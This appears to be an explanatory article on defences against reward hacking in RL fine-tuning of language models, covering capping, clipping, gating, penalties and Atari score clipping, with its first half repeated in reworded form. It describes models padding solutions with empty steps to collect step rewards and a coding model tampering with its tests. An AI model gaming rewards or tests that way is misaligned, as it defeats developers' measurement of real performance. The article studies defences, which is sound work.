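# Defences against reward hacking in RL fine-tuning and their side effects on the primary reward

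## Primary and auxiliary rewards, and how a reward can be limited

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, when a model can already write fluent text, in a stage called RL fine-tuning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a program or a second network scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model towards the answers that scored well. Developers do not have to write out the ideal answer, but they do have to define the score, which is rarely a perfect measure of what they want. Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to raise the score in a way that does not serve what the score is meant to measure.

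Many training runs add auxiliary rewards to the primary reward for the task, such as rewards for sound reasoning steps, short answers or a tidy format. Models learn to increase these extra rewards without doing the task any better. The common response is to limit the auxiliary rewards. This can work, but it can also remove the guidance that made them useful, or lower performance on the task.

### How a reward changes a model

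The model being trained is called the policy. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual setup, in which the reward is zero at every token until the response ends. The policy then receives a single number, for instance 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

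That number is hard to interpret on its own. A reward of 0.6 is good on a prompt where the policy usually gets 0.2 and poor on one where it usually gets 0.9. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how much better a sampled output scored than some baseline. A positive advantage raises the probability of the output and a negative one lowers it, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

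The two dominant algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which usually trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic because it takes a lot of memory and compute, being typically about as large as the policy, and is hard to train when only the last token receives a score. GRPO instead samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of an output is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, and this division matters for auxiliary rewards.

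### Adding a second reward

Write P for the primary reward, which scores the task, and A for an auxiliary reward, which is any further term that guides or restrains the policy. With a weight w, the total is

R = P + w·A.

Gao, Xu and colleagues trained mathematics models on a sum of this kind in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024). Their P is the correctness of the final answer, and their A is the sum of the scores that a process reward model (a network trained to judge each step of a solution) gives to the steps. They weighted correctness at 5 and the step scores at 1. DeepSeek-AI summed an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), a correct answer earns 1.0 and good formatting adds 0.1, so the total can be 1.1, 1.0, 0.1 (for a wrong answer in good format) or 0.

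Yang and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums like these as the normal practice. They list response length, format, style, readability and step-to-step progress as targets for auxiliary rewards.

Adding A helps when a problem is so hard that every sampled output may fail. Suppose the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, and GRPO samples 16 outputs per prompt, as DeepSeek-AI did. All 16 fail about 44% of the time (0.95^16). Every reward and advantage in the group is then 0, so the policy learns nothing from it. Rewarding good steps distinguishes between the failed attempts. But it also makes the reward less robust, because each added component gives the policy something new to exploit, as Yang and colleagues note.

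Whether a policy gains from exploitation depends on how the total reward ranks its options. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a proxy reward (a measurable stand-in for what the designers want) misspecified if it does not preserve the true objective's preference order. By this definition, a reward is well specified if it ranks the behaviours the policy can reach in the order the designers want, even if the sizes of the rewards are wrong.

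The words "can reach" are there because of a theorem by Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022). *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies (every possible assignment of probabilities to actions), a proxy that orders policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. Over a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist. So it makes little sense to call a reward well-specified without saying which policies the model can reach. A step reward may order behaviour correctly for a model that never writes more than ten steps, and stop doing so once training has made forty-step answers likely.

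### Ways of limiting a reward

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced "reward capping" to the safety literature as one of ten preliminary approaches to reward hacking. It briefly suggested that a simple maximum on the reward might be enough in some cases, but noted two reservations.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives two reservations about capping reward. The first is that a cap can stop an extreme strategy with a low probability and a very high payoff, but it can't stop a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess from closing its eyes. That robot collects only the ordinary reward for a clean room, so it never reaches a cap set above that level. The second is that designers might have to cap the total reward rather than the reward at each timestep. For example, another robot in the paper earns reward for each mess it cleans, so it makes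 messes to clean. It earns a normal amount for each cleaning, and only the total is too high.

Several techniques have grown up around the same idea, and the differences between them matter for everything that follows.

Clipping replaces any value outside a range [a, b] with the nearest end of that range: clip(r, a, b) = min(max(r, a), b). The range can be fixed or can move during training. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of reshaping a reward that a network learned from preference data, including clip(r, μ − s, μ + s), where μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the reward.

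A cap limits the reward from above only. If a response has steps with rewards a₁, a₂ and so on, a per-step cap replaces each with min(aₜ, c) before adding them up. A total cap adds up the steps first and then gives min(w·Σaₜ, C). The two coincide for a reward that arrives once per response, as in the ceiling min(r, 5.0) that Fu and colleagues also tried, but they behave very differently for step rewards. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes another option, a method named PURE that does not add up the steps at all. It gives priority to the worst step's reward and suppresses the others, so extra good steps add no reward.

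A saturating reward is the original reward r passed through a curve that flattens. Fu and colleagues used the sigmoid, R = σ(r − r_ref) with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where r_ref is the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt. The first unit of improvement over the reference raises R from 0.50 to 0.73, and the fifth raises it by about 0.01. Unlike a hard cap, the sigmoid never maps two different rewards to the same value, though far from the reference the difference is too small to matter much.

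Gating adds the auxiliary reward only when the primary reward reaches a threshold τ: R = P + w·A if P ≥ τ, and R = P otherwise. With a correctness reward of 0 or 1 and τ = 1, only correct answers receive the auxiliary reward.

A penalty subtracts from the primary reward. In its simplest form, R = P − λ·max(0, L − L₀), where L might be the length of the response and L₀ the length allowed without penalty. The KL penalty subtracts β·log(π/π_ref) at each token, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting model give the token. It is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and on average the deduction grows as the two models drift apart. PPO users commonly put this term inside the reward. GRPO puts a version of it in the training objective instead, which *DeepSeekMath* explains is to avoid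 complicating the calculation of the advantages.

Some techniques fall between these categories. The Clip rule of Gao and colleagues scores each step as min(r − η, 0) for a threshold η. This per-step cap of zero turns a bonus into a penalty, because steps with r below η score negative and all others score zero. Adding steps therefore cannot raise the sum above zero.

PPO has its own form of clipping, which is easily confused with reward clipping. It clips the ratio of an action's probability under the updated policy to its probability before the update. With Schulman and colleagues' setting of ε = 0.2, the ratio is clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2. If a token with a positive advantage had probability 0.10, raising it above 0.12 does not improve the objective further. This keeps each update small. On seven simulated robot tasks, the average normalised score was 0.82 with ratio clipping and −0.39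 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

Ratio clipping does not prevent reward hacking, though. A worthless output with an enormous reward still has a positive advantage, so the policy moves towards it in many small updates instead of one large one. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a low clip ratio cuts off the gradient for many tokens and degrades the model's performance, while a high one may make training unstable. As well as clipping ratios, the standard PPO code clips rewards, usually to the range from −5 to 5 or from −10 to 10. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) lists reward clipping among the algorithm's unadvertised optimisations.

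### A worked example

Suppose a mathematics task gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for each step that a step-checker approves. On an easy problem, the policy can write an honest 6-step solution, which is right 80% of the time, or a padded 40-step one, which is right 30% of the time. If the checker approves every step, the honest solution earns 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 on average, compared with 0.3 + 4.0 = 4.3 for the padded one. Each reward is sensible, but their sum is badly misspecified, and training will favour padding.

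With the step total capped at 0.5, the honest solution earns 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 and the padded one earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so the honest solution scores higher.

The cap can fail on a hard problem. Suppose an honest attempt has 2 steps and a 5% chance of success, so its expected reward is 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25. Five empty steps that the checker approves have no chance of success, but they earn more, 0.5, because they reach the cap without exceeding it. The table shows the same four behaviours under the other techniques.

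| Rule for the step reward | Easy: honest | Easy: padded | Hard: honest | Hard: empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.40 | 4.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Per-step cap of 0.05 | 1.10 | 2.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Total cap of 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Saturation towards 0.5, by 0.5·(1 − e^(−2wA)) | 1.15 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Penalty of 0.1 per step beyond the tenth | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
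| Gate: pay steps only if the answer is correct | 1.28 | 1.50 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Gate and total cap of 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The per-step cap halves the reward for each step, but padding is still the best choice on both problems. Saturation behaves much like the total cap. The penalty makes padding lose on the easy problem, but only by 0.1, and a slightly more lenient setting would have erased that margin. Gating has the opposite effect from capping. It fixes the hard problem, where empty steps now earn nothing, but on the easy problem a padded solution that happens to be right still collects enough reward for its steps, the full 4.0, to win.

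Only the gate and the cap together get both problems right. But on the hard problem, a gate gives zero reward to nineteen attempts in twenty, whatever the quality of their steps. That is the same sparse signal the designers had before they added the step reward. The gate makes the step reward safer, but removes its guidance where the policy needed it.

The example also shows how to separate the effect of adding an auxiliary reward from the effect of limiting it. With the correctness reward alone, the honest solution is the better option on the easy problem, with an expected P of 0.8. Adding the unlimited step reward lowers P to 0.3, a loss of 0.5. Capping the step reward brings P back to 0.8, which recovers the whole loss. Measuring both effects requires three training runs: one without the auxiliary term, one with the term unlimited, and one with the limit in place. An experiment that reports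 only the last two can show that the limit helps, but not that the term was worth adding.

The table omits one option. On the hard problem, the policy could write its 2 honest steps and then add 3 empty ones, for an average reward of 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, the highest possible under the total cap. A policy that maximised the capped sum would do this, and the only drawback would be a longer answer. Training may not find this option, because the policy gets the 0.5 for empty steps on every attempt, while the extra 0.05 comes from a single success in twenty.

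### How much primary reward a bounded term can cost

There is a general version of the argument for capping. Let P(π) be the expected primary reward of a policy π, and B(π) its expected weighted auxiliary reward after any limit has done its work. Suppose B(π) always lies between 0 and some number C. Call the policy with the highest P π*, and the policy with the highest sum π̂. Since no policy has a higher sum than π̂,

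P(π̂) + B(π̂) ≥ P(π*) + B(π*).

Moving terms across gives

P(π*) − P(π̂) ≤ B(π̂) − B(π*) ≤ C.

The last step holds because B(π̂) is at most C and B(π*) is at least 0. The policy that maximises the sum therefore earns a primary reward at most C below the best achievable. Wu, Kang and Yin (2026) prove the same bound in *IncentRL* for a weighted penalty of limited size, and note that the argument is standard.

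The middle expression is a more useful bound than C. The loss cannot exceed the auxiliary reward that π̂ collects beyond what the best policy gets, so if the best policy reaches the cap without padding, the loss is zero. That is why the cap of 0.5 worked on the easy problem, where six honest steps reach it. On the hard problem, two honest steps earn only 0.2, and the remaining 0.3 was worth more than a 5% chance of being right. A cap of 0.2 would have protected the hard problem (0.25 against 0.20), but on the easy one it would have stopped rewarding steps after the second of six. A single cap for problems of different lengths must be too high for the short ones or too low for the long ones.

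For a pure penalty, where B is never above zero, the same expression shows that the loss is at most the penalty the best policy itself incurs. However harsh the penalty is, it can cause a loss at the optimum only if it falls on good behaviour by mistake.

Wu and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for the best policy to stay the same: at every decision, the best action beats the runner-up by more than C in expected primary reward. The condition is not necessary, since the gap between the two easy solutions is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, no larger than the cap, and the honest solution still came out ahead. They add that the condition gives no practical guarantee unless both the gap and the bound are known, and for a language model the gap is seldom known.

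Most practitioners would probably say that a designer should take less comfort from all this than the algebra suggests, for fairly concrete reasons.

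## Primary and auxiliary rewards, and how a reward can be limited

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, when a model can already write fluent text, and call this stage RL fine-tuning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a program or a second network scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model towards the answers that scored well. Nobody has to write out the ideal answer, but somebody has to define the score, which is rarely a perfect measure of what its designers want. Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to raise the score in a way that does not serve what the score should measure.

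Many training runs combine a primary reward for the task with auxiliary rewards for sound reasoning steps, short answers or a tidy format. Models learn to increase the auxiliary rewards without doing the task any better. The common response is to limit these rewards. This can work, but it can also remove the guidance that made them useful, or lower performance on the task.

### How a reward changes a model

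The model being trained is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the prompt and the text so far. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward is zero at every token until the response ends, when the policy receives a single number, for instance 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

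A reward is hard to interpret on its own. A reward of 0.6 is good on a prompt where the policy usually gets 0.2 and poor on one where it usually gets 0.9. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how much better a sampled output scored than some baseline. A positive advantage raises the probability of the output and a negative one lowers it, and the change is bigger when the advantage is further from zero.

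The two dominant algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the baseline. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which usually trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come. This takes a lot of memory and compute for language models. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic because it is typically about as large as the policy and is hard to train when only the last token receives a score. GRPO instead samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. An output's advantage is its reward minus this mean, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this division matters for auxiliary rewards.

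### Adding a second reward

Write P for the primary reward, which scores the task, and A for an auxiliary reward, which is any further term that guides or restrains the policy. With a weight w, the total is

R = P + w·A.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained mathematics models on a sum of this kind. Their P is the correctness of the final answer, and their A is the sum of the scores that a process reward model (a network trained to judge each step of a solution) gives to the steps. They gave correctness a weight of 5 and the step scores a weight of 1. DeepSeek-AI, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), added an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), a correct answer earns 1.0 and good formatting adds 0.1, so the possible totals are 1.1, 1.0, 0.1 and 0, with 0.1 going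 to a wrong answer in good format.

Yang and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums like these as the normal practice. They list response length, format, style, readability and progress from step to step as targets for auxiliary rewards.

Adding A helps on hard problems, where every sampled output may fail. Suppose the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, and GRPO samples 16 outputs per prompt, as in *DeepSeek-R1*. All 16 fail about 44% of the time (0.95 to the sixteenth power). Every reward and advantage in such a group is then 0, so the policy learns nothing from it. A reward for good steps can give the failed outputs different rewards, which lets the policy learn from them. It also reduces robustness, because each added component gives the policy something new to exploit, as Yang and colleagues note.

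Whether a policy gains from exploiting its reward depends on how the total reward ranks the policy's options. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a proxy reward (a measurable stand-in for what the designers want) misspecified when it fails to preserve the preference order of the true objective. A well-specified reward therefore ranks the behaviours the policy can reach in the order the designers want, though the sizes of the rewards may be off.

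The words "can reach" are there because of a theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022). The paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. It proves that over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning every possible assignment of probabilities to actions, a proxy that orders policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. Over a finite set of policies, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist. So it makes little sense to call a reward well-specified without saying which policies it applies to. For example, a step reward may order behaviour correctly for a model that never writes more than ten steps, but stop doing so once training has made forty-step answers likely.

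### Ways of limiting a reward

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) briefly suggested "reward capping" as one of ten preliminary approaches to reward hacking. It said that simply setting a maximum reward might be enough in some cases, but added two reservations.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes two limits of capping rewards. A cap can prevent an extreme strategy with a low probability and a very high payoff, but it can't stop a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess from closing its eyes, because the robot then collects only the ordinary reward for a clean room. Designers might also have to cap the total reward rather than the reward at each timestep. For example, another robot in the paper earns a reward for each mess it cleans, so it makes messes to clean up. Each cleaning earns a normal reward, and only the total is too high.

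Clipping replaces any value outside a range with the nearest end of the range: clip(r, a, b) = min(max(r, a), b). The range can be fixed or can move during training. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of reshaping the output of a reward model, a network trained to predict preferences between answers. One was clip(r, μ − s, μ + s), where μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the reward.

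A cap limits the reward from above only. If a response has steps with rewards a₁, a₂ and so on, a per-step cap replaces each with min(aₜ, c) before adding them up. A total cap adds the steps up first and then limits the weighted sum to min(w·Σaₜ, C). The two coincide for a reward that arrives once per response, as in the ceiling min(r, 5.0) that Fu and colleagues also tried, but they behave very differently for step rewards. Another option is not to add the steps up at all. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes PURE, a method that gives priority to the worst step's reward and suppresses the others, so extra good steps add nothing to the reward.

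A saturating reward is the original reward passed through a curve that flattens at high values. Fu and colleagues used the sigmoid, R = σ(r − r_ref) with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where r_ref is the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt. The first unit of improvement over the reference raises the result from 0.50 to 0.73, and the fifth raises it by about 0.01. Unlike a hard cap, the curve never makes two different rewards exactly equal, though far from r_ref the difference is too small to matter much.

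Gating adds the auxiliary reward A, scaled by a weight w, only when the primary reward P reaches a threshold τ: R = P + w·A if P ≥ τ, and R = P otherwise. If P is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, then with τ = 1 only correct answers receive the auxiliary reward.

A penalty is subtracted from the primary reward P. In its simplest form, R = P − λ·max(0, L − L₀), where L might be the length of the response and L₀ the length above which the penalty applies. The KL penalty is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It subtracts β·log(π/π_ref) at each token, where π is the probability the current policy gives to the token and π_ref is the probability the starting model gave it. On average, the deduction grows as the policy moves further from the starting model. PPO users commonly include this term in the reward,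 while GRPO puts a version of it in the training objective, which, according to *DeepSeekMath*, avoids complicating the advantage calculation.

Some techniques fall between these categories. The Clip rule of Gao and colleagues scores each step as min(r − η, 0) for a threshold η. This caps each step's score at zero, turning a bonus into a penalty for steps where r is below η. Extra steps therefore cannot push the sum above zero.

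PPO has its own clipping operation, which is easy to confuse with reward clipping. Schulman and colleagues clip the ratio of an action's probability under the updated policy to its probability before the update. Their setting ε = 0.2 gives a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. If a token with a positive advantage had probability 0.10, raising it above 0.12 would not improve the objective any further. This keeps single updates small. On seven simulated robot tasks, the average normalised score was 0.82 with ratio clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

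Ratio clipping does not defend against reward hacking, though. A worthless output with an enormous reward still has a positive advantage, and the policy moves towards it in many small updates instead of one large one. Ratio clipping also has drawbacks. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a low clip ratio cuts off the gradient for many tokens and degrades the model's performance, while a high one may make training unstable. The standard PPO code clips rewards as well as the ratio. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) lists reward clipping, usually to the range from −5 to 5 or from −10 to 10, among the algorithm's code-level optimisations.

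### A worked example

Suppose a mathematics task gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for each step that a step-checker approves. On an easy problem, the policy can write an honest 6-step solution that is right 80% of the time or a padded 40-step solution that is right 30% of the time. If the checker approves every step, the honest solution earns 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 on average and the padded one earns 0.3 + 4.0 = 4.3. The sum of these two sensible rewards is badly misspecified, and training will favour padding.

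With the step total capped at 0.5, the honest solution gets the higher reward, 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, compared with 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 for the padded one.

The cap can fail on a hard problem. An honest attempt with 2 steps and a 5% chance of success earns an expected reward of 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25. Five empty steps that the checker approves reach the cap exactly and earn 0.5, more than the honest attempt, despite having no chance of success. The table applies the other techniques to the same four behaviours.

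| Rule for the step reward | Easy: honest | Easy: padded | Hard: honest | Hard: empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.40 | 4.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Per-step cap of 0.05 | 1.10 | 2.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Total cap of 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Saturation towards 0.5, by 0.5·(1 − e^(−2wA)) | 1.15 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Penalty of 0.1 per step beyond the tenth | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
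| Gate: pay for steps only if the answer is correct | 1.28 | 1.50 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Gate and total cap of 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The per-step cap halves the reward for each step, but padding is still the best choice on both problems. Saturation behaves much like the total cap. The penalty fixes the easy problem by a margin of only 0.1, which a slightly more lenient setting would have erased. Gating has the opposite effect from capping. It fixes the hard problem, because empty steps there now earn nothing, but on the easy problem a padded solution that happens to be right still earns the full 4.0 for its steps, which is enough to keep padding the best choice.

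Only the gate and the cap together work correctly on both problems. On the hard problem, however, the gate now gives nineteen attempts in twenty zero reward, whatever the quality of their steps. The signal there is as sparse as it was before the designers added the step reward, so the gate makes the reward safer but removes guidance where the policy needed it.

The example also separates the effect on P of adding the auxiliary reward from the effect of limiting it. With the correctness reward alone, the better option on the easy problem is the honest solution, with an expected P of 0.8. Adding the unlimited step reward lowers P to 0.3, a loss of 0.5, and capping the step reward restores P to 0.8. Measuring both effects requires three training runs: one without the auxiliary term, one with the term unlimited, and one with the limit in place. An experiment that reports only the last two can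 show that a limit helps, but not that the term was worth adding.

The table omits one option. On the hard problem, the policy could write its 2 honest steps and then add 3 empty ones, for 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, which is more than any other option earns under the total cap. A policy that maximised the capped sum would do this, and the only drawback would be a longer answer. Training may not find this option, because the 0.5 for empty steps arrives on every attempt, while the extra 0.05 is an average that comes from one success in twenty attempts.

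### How much primary reward a bounded term can cost

There is a general version of the argument for capping. Let P(π) be the expected primary reward of a policy π, and B(π) its expected weighted auxiliary reward after any limit has done its work. Suppose B(π) always lies between 0 and some number C. Let π* be the policy with the highest P, and π̂ the policy with the highest sum. Since no policy has a higher sum than π̂,

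P(π̂) + B(π̂) ≥ P(π*) + B(π*).

Moving terms across gives

P(π*) − P(π̂) ≤ B(π̂) − B(π*) ≤ C.

The last step holds because B(π̂) is at most C and B(π*) is at least 0. So the policy that maximises the sum earns a primary reward within C of the best achievable. *IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026) proves the same bound for a weighted penalty of limited size and notes that the argument is standard.

The middle expression is more useful than C itself because it limits the loss to the auxiliary reward that π̂ collects beyond what the best policy gets. If the best policy reaches the cap without padding, π̂ cannot collect any more and the loss is zero. The cap of 0.5 worked on the easy problem because six honest steps reach it. On the hard problem, two honest steps earn only 0.2, and the remaining 0.3 available from padding was worth more than a 5% chance of being right. A cap of 0.2 would have protected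 the hard problem, where the honest attempt would have earned 0.25 in expectation and padding 0.20, but it would have given no auxiliary reward for the last four of the six steps on the easy one. A single cap for problems of different lengths will be too high for the short ones or too low for the long ones.

For a pure penalty, where B is never above zero, the same expression implies that the loss is at most the penalty the best policy itself incurs. However harsh the penalty is, it lowers the primary reward at the optimum only if it also applies to good answers.

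Wu and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for the best policy to stay the same, which is that at every decision the best action beats the runner-up by more than C in expected primary reward. The condition is not necessary, since the gap between the two easy solutions is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, no larger than the cap, and the honest solution still came out ahead. Wu and colleagues add that the condition gives no practical guarantee unless one knows both the gap and the bound, and developers of language models seldom know the gap.

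C is an absolute amount, so on hard problems the bound may permit a policy to lose all of P. For example, if the cap is 0.5 and the best achievable P is 0.05, a policy that settles on empty steps is well within the bound but solves nothing.

The bound C also applies only to a policy that maximizes the sum, which training may never reach. A policy that falls short of the highest sum by ε can lose up to C + ε of the primary reward, and we can't derive ε for an actual run from the theory. This is a particular concern with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group and so removes the size of the differences between them. Suppose four answers are all wrong but two are well formatted. Under the scoring rule from *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, their rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the advantages are +1,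 +1, −1 and −1. Two correct and two wrong answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 produce the same advantages. Whenever the outputs in a group tie on the primary reward, capping the auxiliary reward does not keep its effect on the update small.

A per-step cap does not give a fixed C, because if each step can earn up to c, the total can reach c times the number of steps. In Wu and colleagues' setting, a discount factor γ shrinks later rewards and keeps the total below c/(1 − γ), which is 100c at γ = 0.99. Yang and colleagues report that language-model training nearly always sets γ to 1, so only the maximum response length limits the total. Gao and colleagues recorded a return of 146.42 on one padded mathematics solution, using a process reward model that gives each step at most 1.

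The bound protects the primary reward P, whatever P measures. Wang and colleagues stress that even programmatic checks are narrow, since they reward a verifiable result regardless of how the model reached it. A coding model that passes its tests by tampering with them earns the full primary reward, and no cap on the auxiliary reward will prevent this.

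## Score clipping in Atari games

The bound in the last section covers limits on an auxiliary reward. Researchers who trained agents to play Atari 2600 games instead clipped their only reward, the game's own score. They did this to stabilise learning, whereas clipping learned rewards for language models guards against a faulty score. They also reported the game score as their final result, so the experiments show the side effects of clipping without reward hacking as a confounding factor.

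This work is now mostly historical. Castro (2025) notes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that researchers increasingly regard the Atari benchmark as saturated.

### Why DQN clipped the score

DQN (Deep Q-Network), which Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, learns to predict the value of each action. This value is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. After a step with reward R, the training target for the prediction is

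Y = R + γ·max Q(s′, a′),

where Q(s′, a′) is the network's own estimate for action a′ in the next state s′, and the maximum is over the available actions. The further the prediction is from the target, the bigger the update to the network, so a game with large rewards produces large updates. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, show that the problem is worse below the network's last layer, where doubling the targets quadruples the updates.

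In Pong, a player gains or loses one point at a time. Other games award hundreds or thousands of points at once, and a learning rate that suits Pong would be far too high for them. Mnih and colleagues wanted to use the same settings for every game, so they clipped all rewards to the range from −1 to 1. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which tested a forerunner of DQN on seven games, had already set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. It acknowledged that this could affect performance because the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

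Atari scores change in whole points, so clipping leaves only the sign of each change. The agent then maximises how often it scores minus how often it loses points, with the usual discount for delay, instead of its score. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, but after clipping it earns 1, the same as a pellet, so two pellets are worth more than the ghost. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler example, a game of bowling with a single throw, where every policy that hits at least one pin is optimal once the reward is clipped.

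The clipped score is misspecified, in the last section's sense, for Bowling, but it is right for Pong because every reward in that game is already within the clipping range. Most games fall between these two. Van Hasselt and colleagues say that aiming to score frequently is a good heuristic for Atari but does not generalise to other domains.

### Pop-Art

Measuring the cost of clipping is harder than switching it off, because without it the updates become unmanageable. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore needed another way to control their size. Their method, Pop-Art, leaves the rewards alone and rescales the learning targets:

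Ỹ = (Y − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the targets. The network learns to predict Ỹ, and multiplying its output by σ and adding μ gives a value in real points. Since this is only a change of units, a better action still has a higher value, and a ghost is still worth more than a pellet.

There is one complication. Whenever μ and σ change, the same network output stands for a different number of points. Suppose the output is 2 when μ = 50 and σ = 10, which means 70 points. If the agent then finds much larger rewards and the statistics move to μ = 200 and σ = 100, an output of 2 would suddenly mean 400. Pop-Art avoids this by adjusting the last layer at the same moment. If that layer has weights w and bias b, the new ones are

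w′ = (σ/σ′)·w and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′,

where σ′ and μ′ are the new statistics. In the example the output becomes −1.3, which still means 70 points. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets".

In a small regression experiment, a network had to predict numbers from 0 to 1,023, with a target of 65,535 once every thousand samples. Rescaling without the adjustment led to high errors on the ordinary numbers after each large one, while the full method did much better.

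Pop-Art also limits the size of normalised targets. If each new target has weight β in the running averages, the absolute value of the normalised target cannot exceed √((1 − β)/β), which is about 100 for β = 0.0001. The bound holds for any reward size because a large reward also raises σ.

### The comparison on 57 games

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained three versions of Double DQN, a refinement of DQN: with clipping, without it, and with Pop-Art instead. They first measured the typical size of the gradients, which determine the updates, in each game. Across 95% of the games, this size varied by more than six orders of magnitude without clipping, almost four with clipping and less than two with Pop-Art. No single learning rate can suit a range of six orders of magnitude, so the useful comparison is between clipping and Pop-Art.

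Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in human-normalised score was 0.4% and the mean difference was 34%, both in favour of Pop-Art. On this scale, 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score.

The mean deserves less weight than the other two figures. Under the paper's stated normalisation of its raw scores, Pop-Art's loss on Video Pinball alone would lower the mean by about 315 percentage points, more than the gains on all other games could offset. So the published mean of +34% presumably comes from a somewhat different calculation.

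The median suggests that clipping hardly mattered, but the raw scores for individual games tell a different story.

| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped | Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 68 | 102 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.9 | 20.6 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
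| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

Clipping distorted the objective in Ms. Pac-Man by giving the agent no more reward for eating a ghost than for eating a pellet. As one would expect, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored 83% more than the clipped agent. In Pong, where clipping doesn't change the rewards, the two agents scored almost the same.

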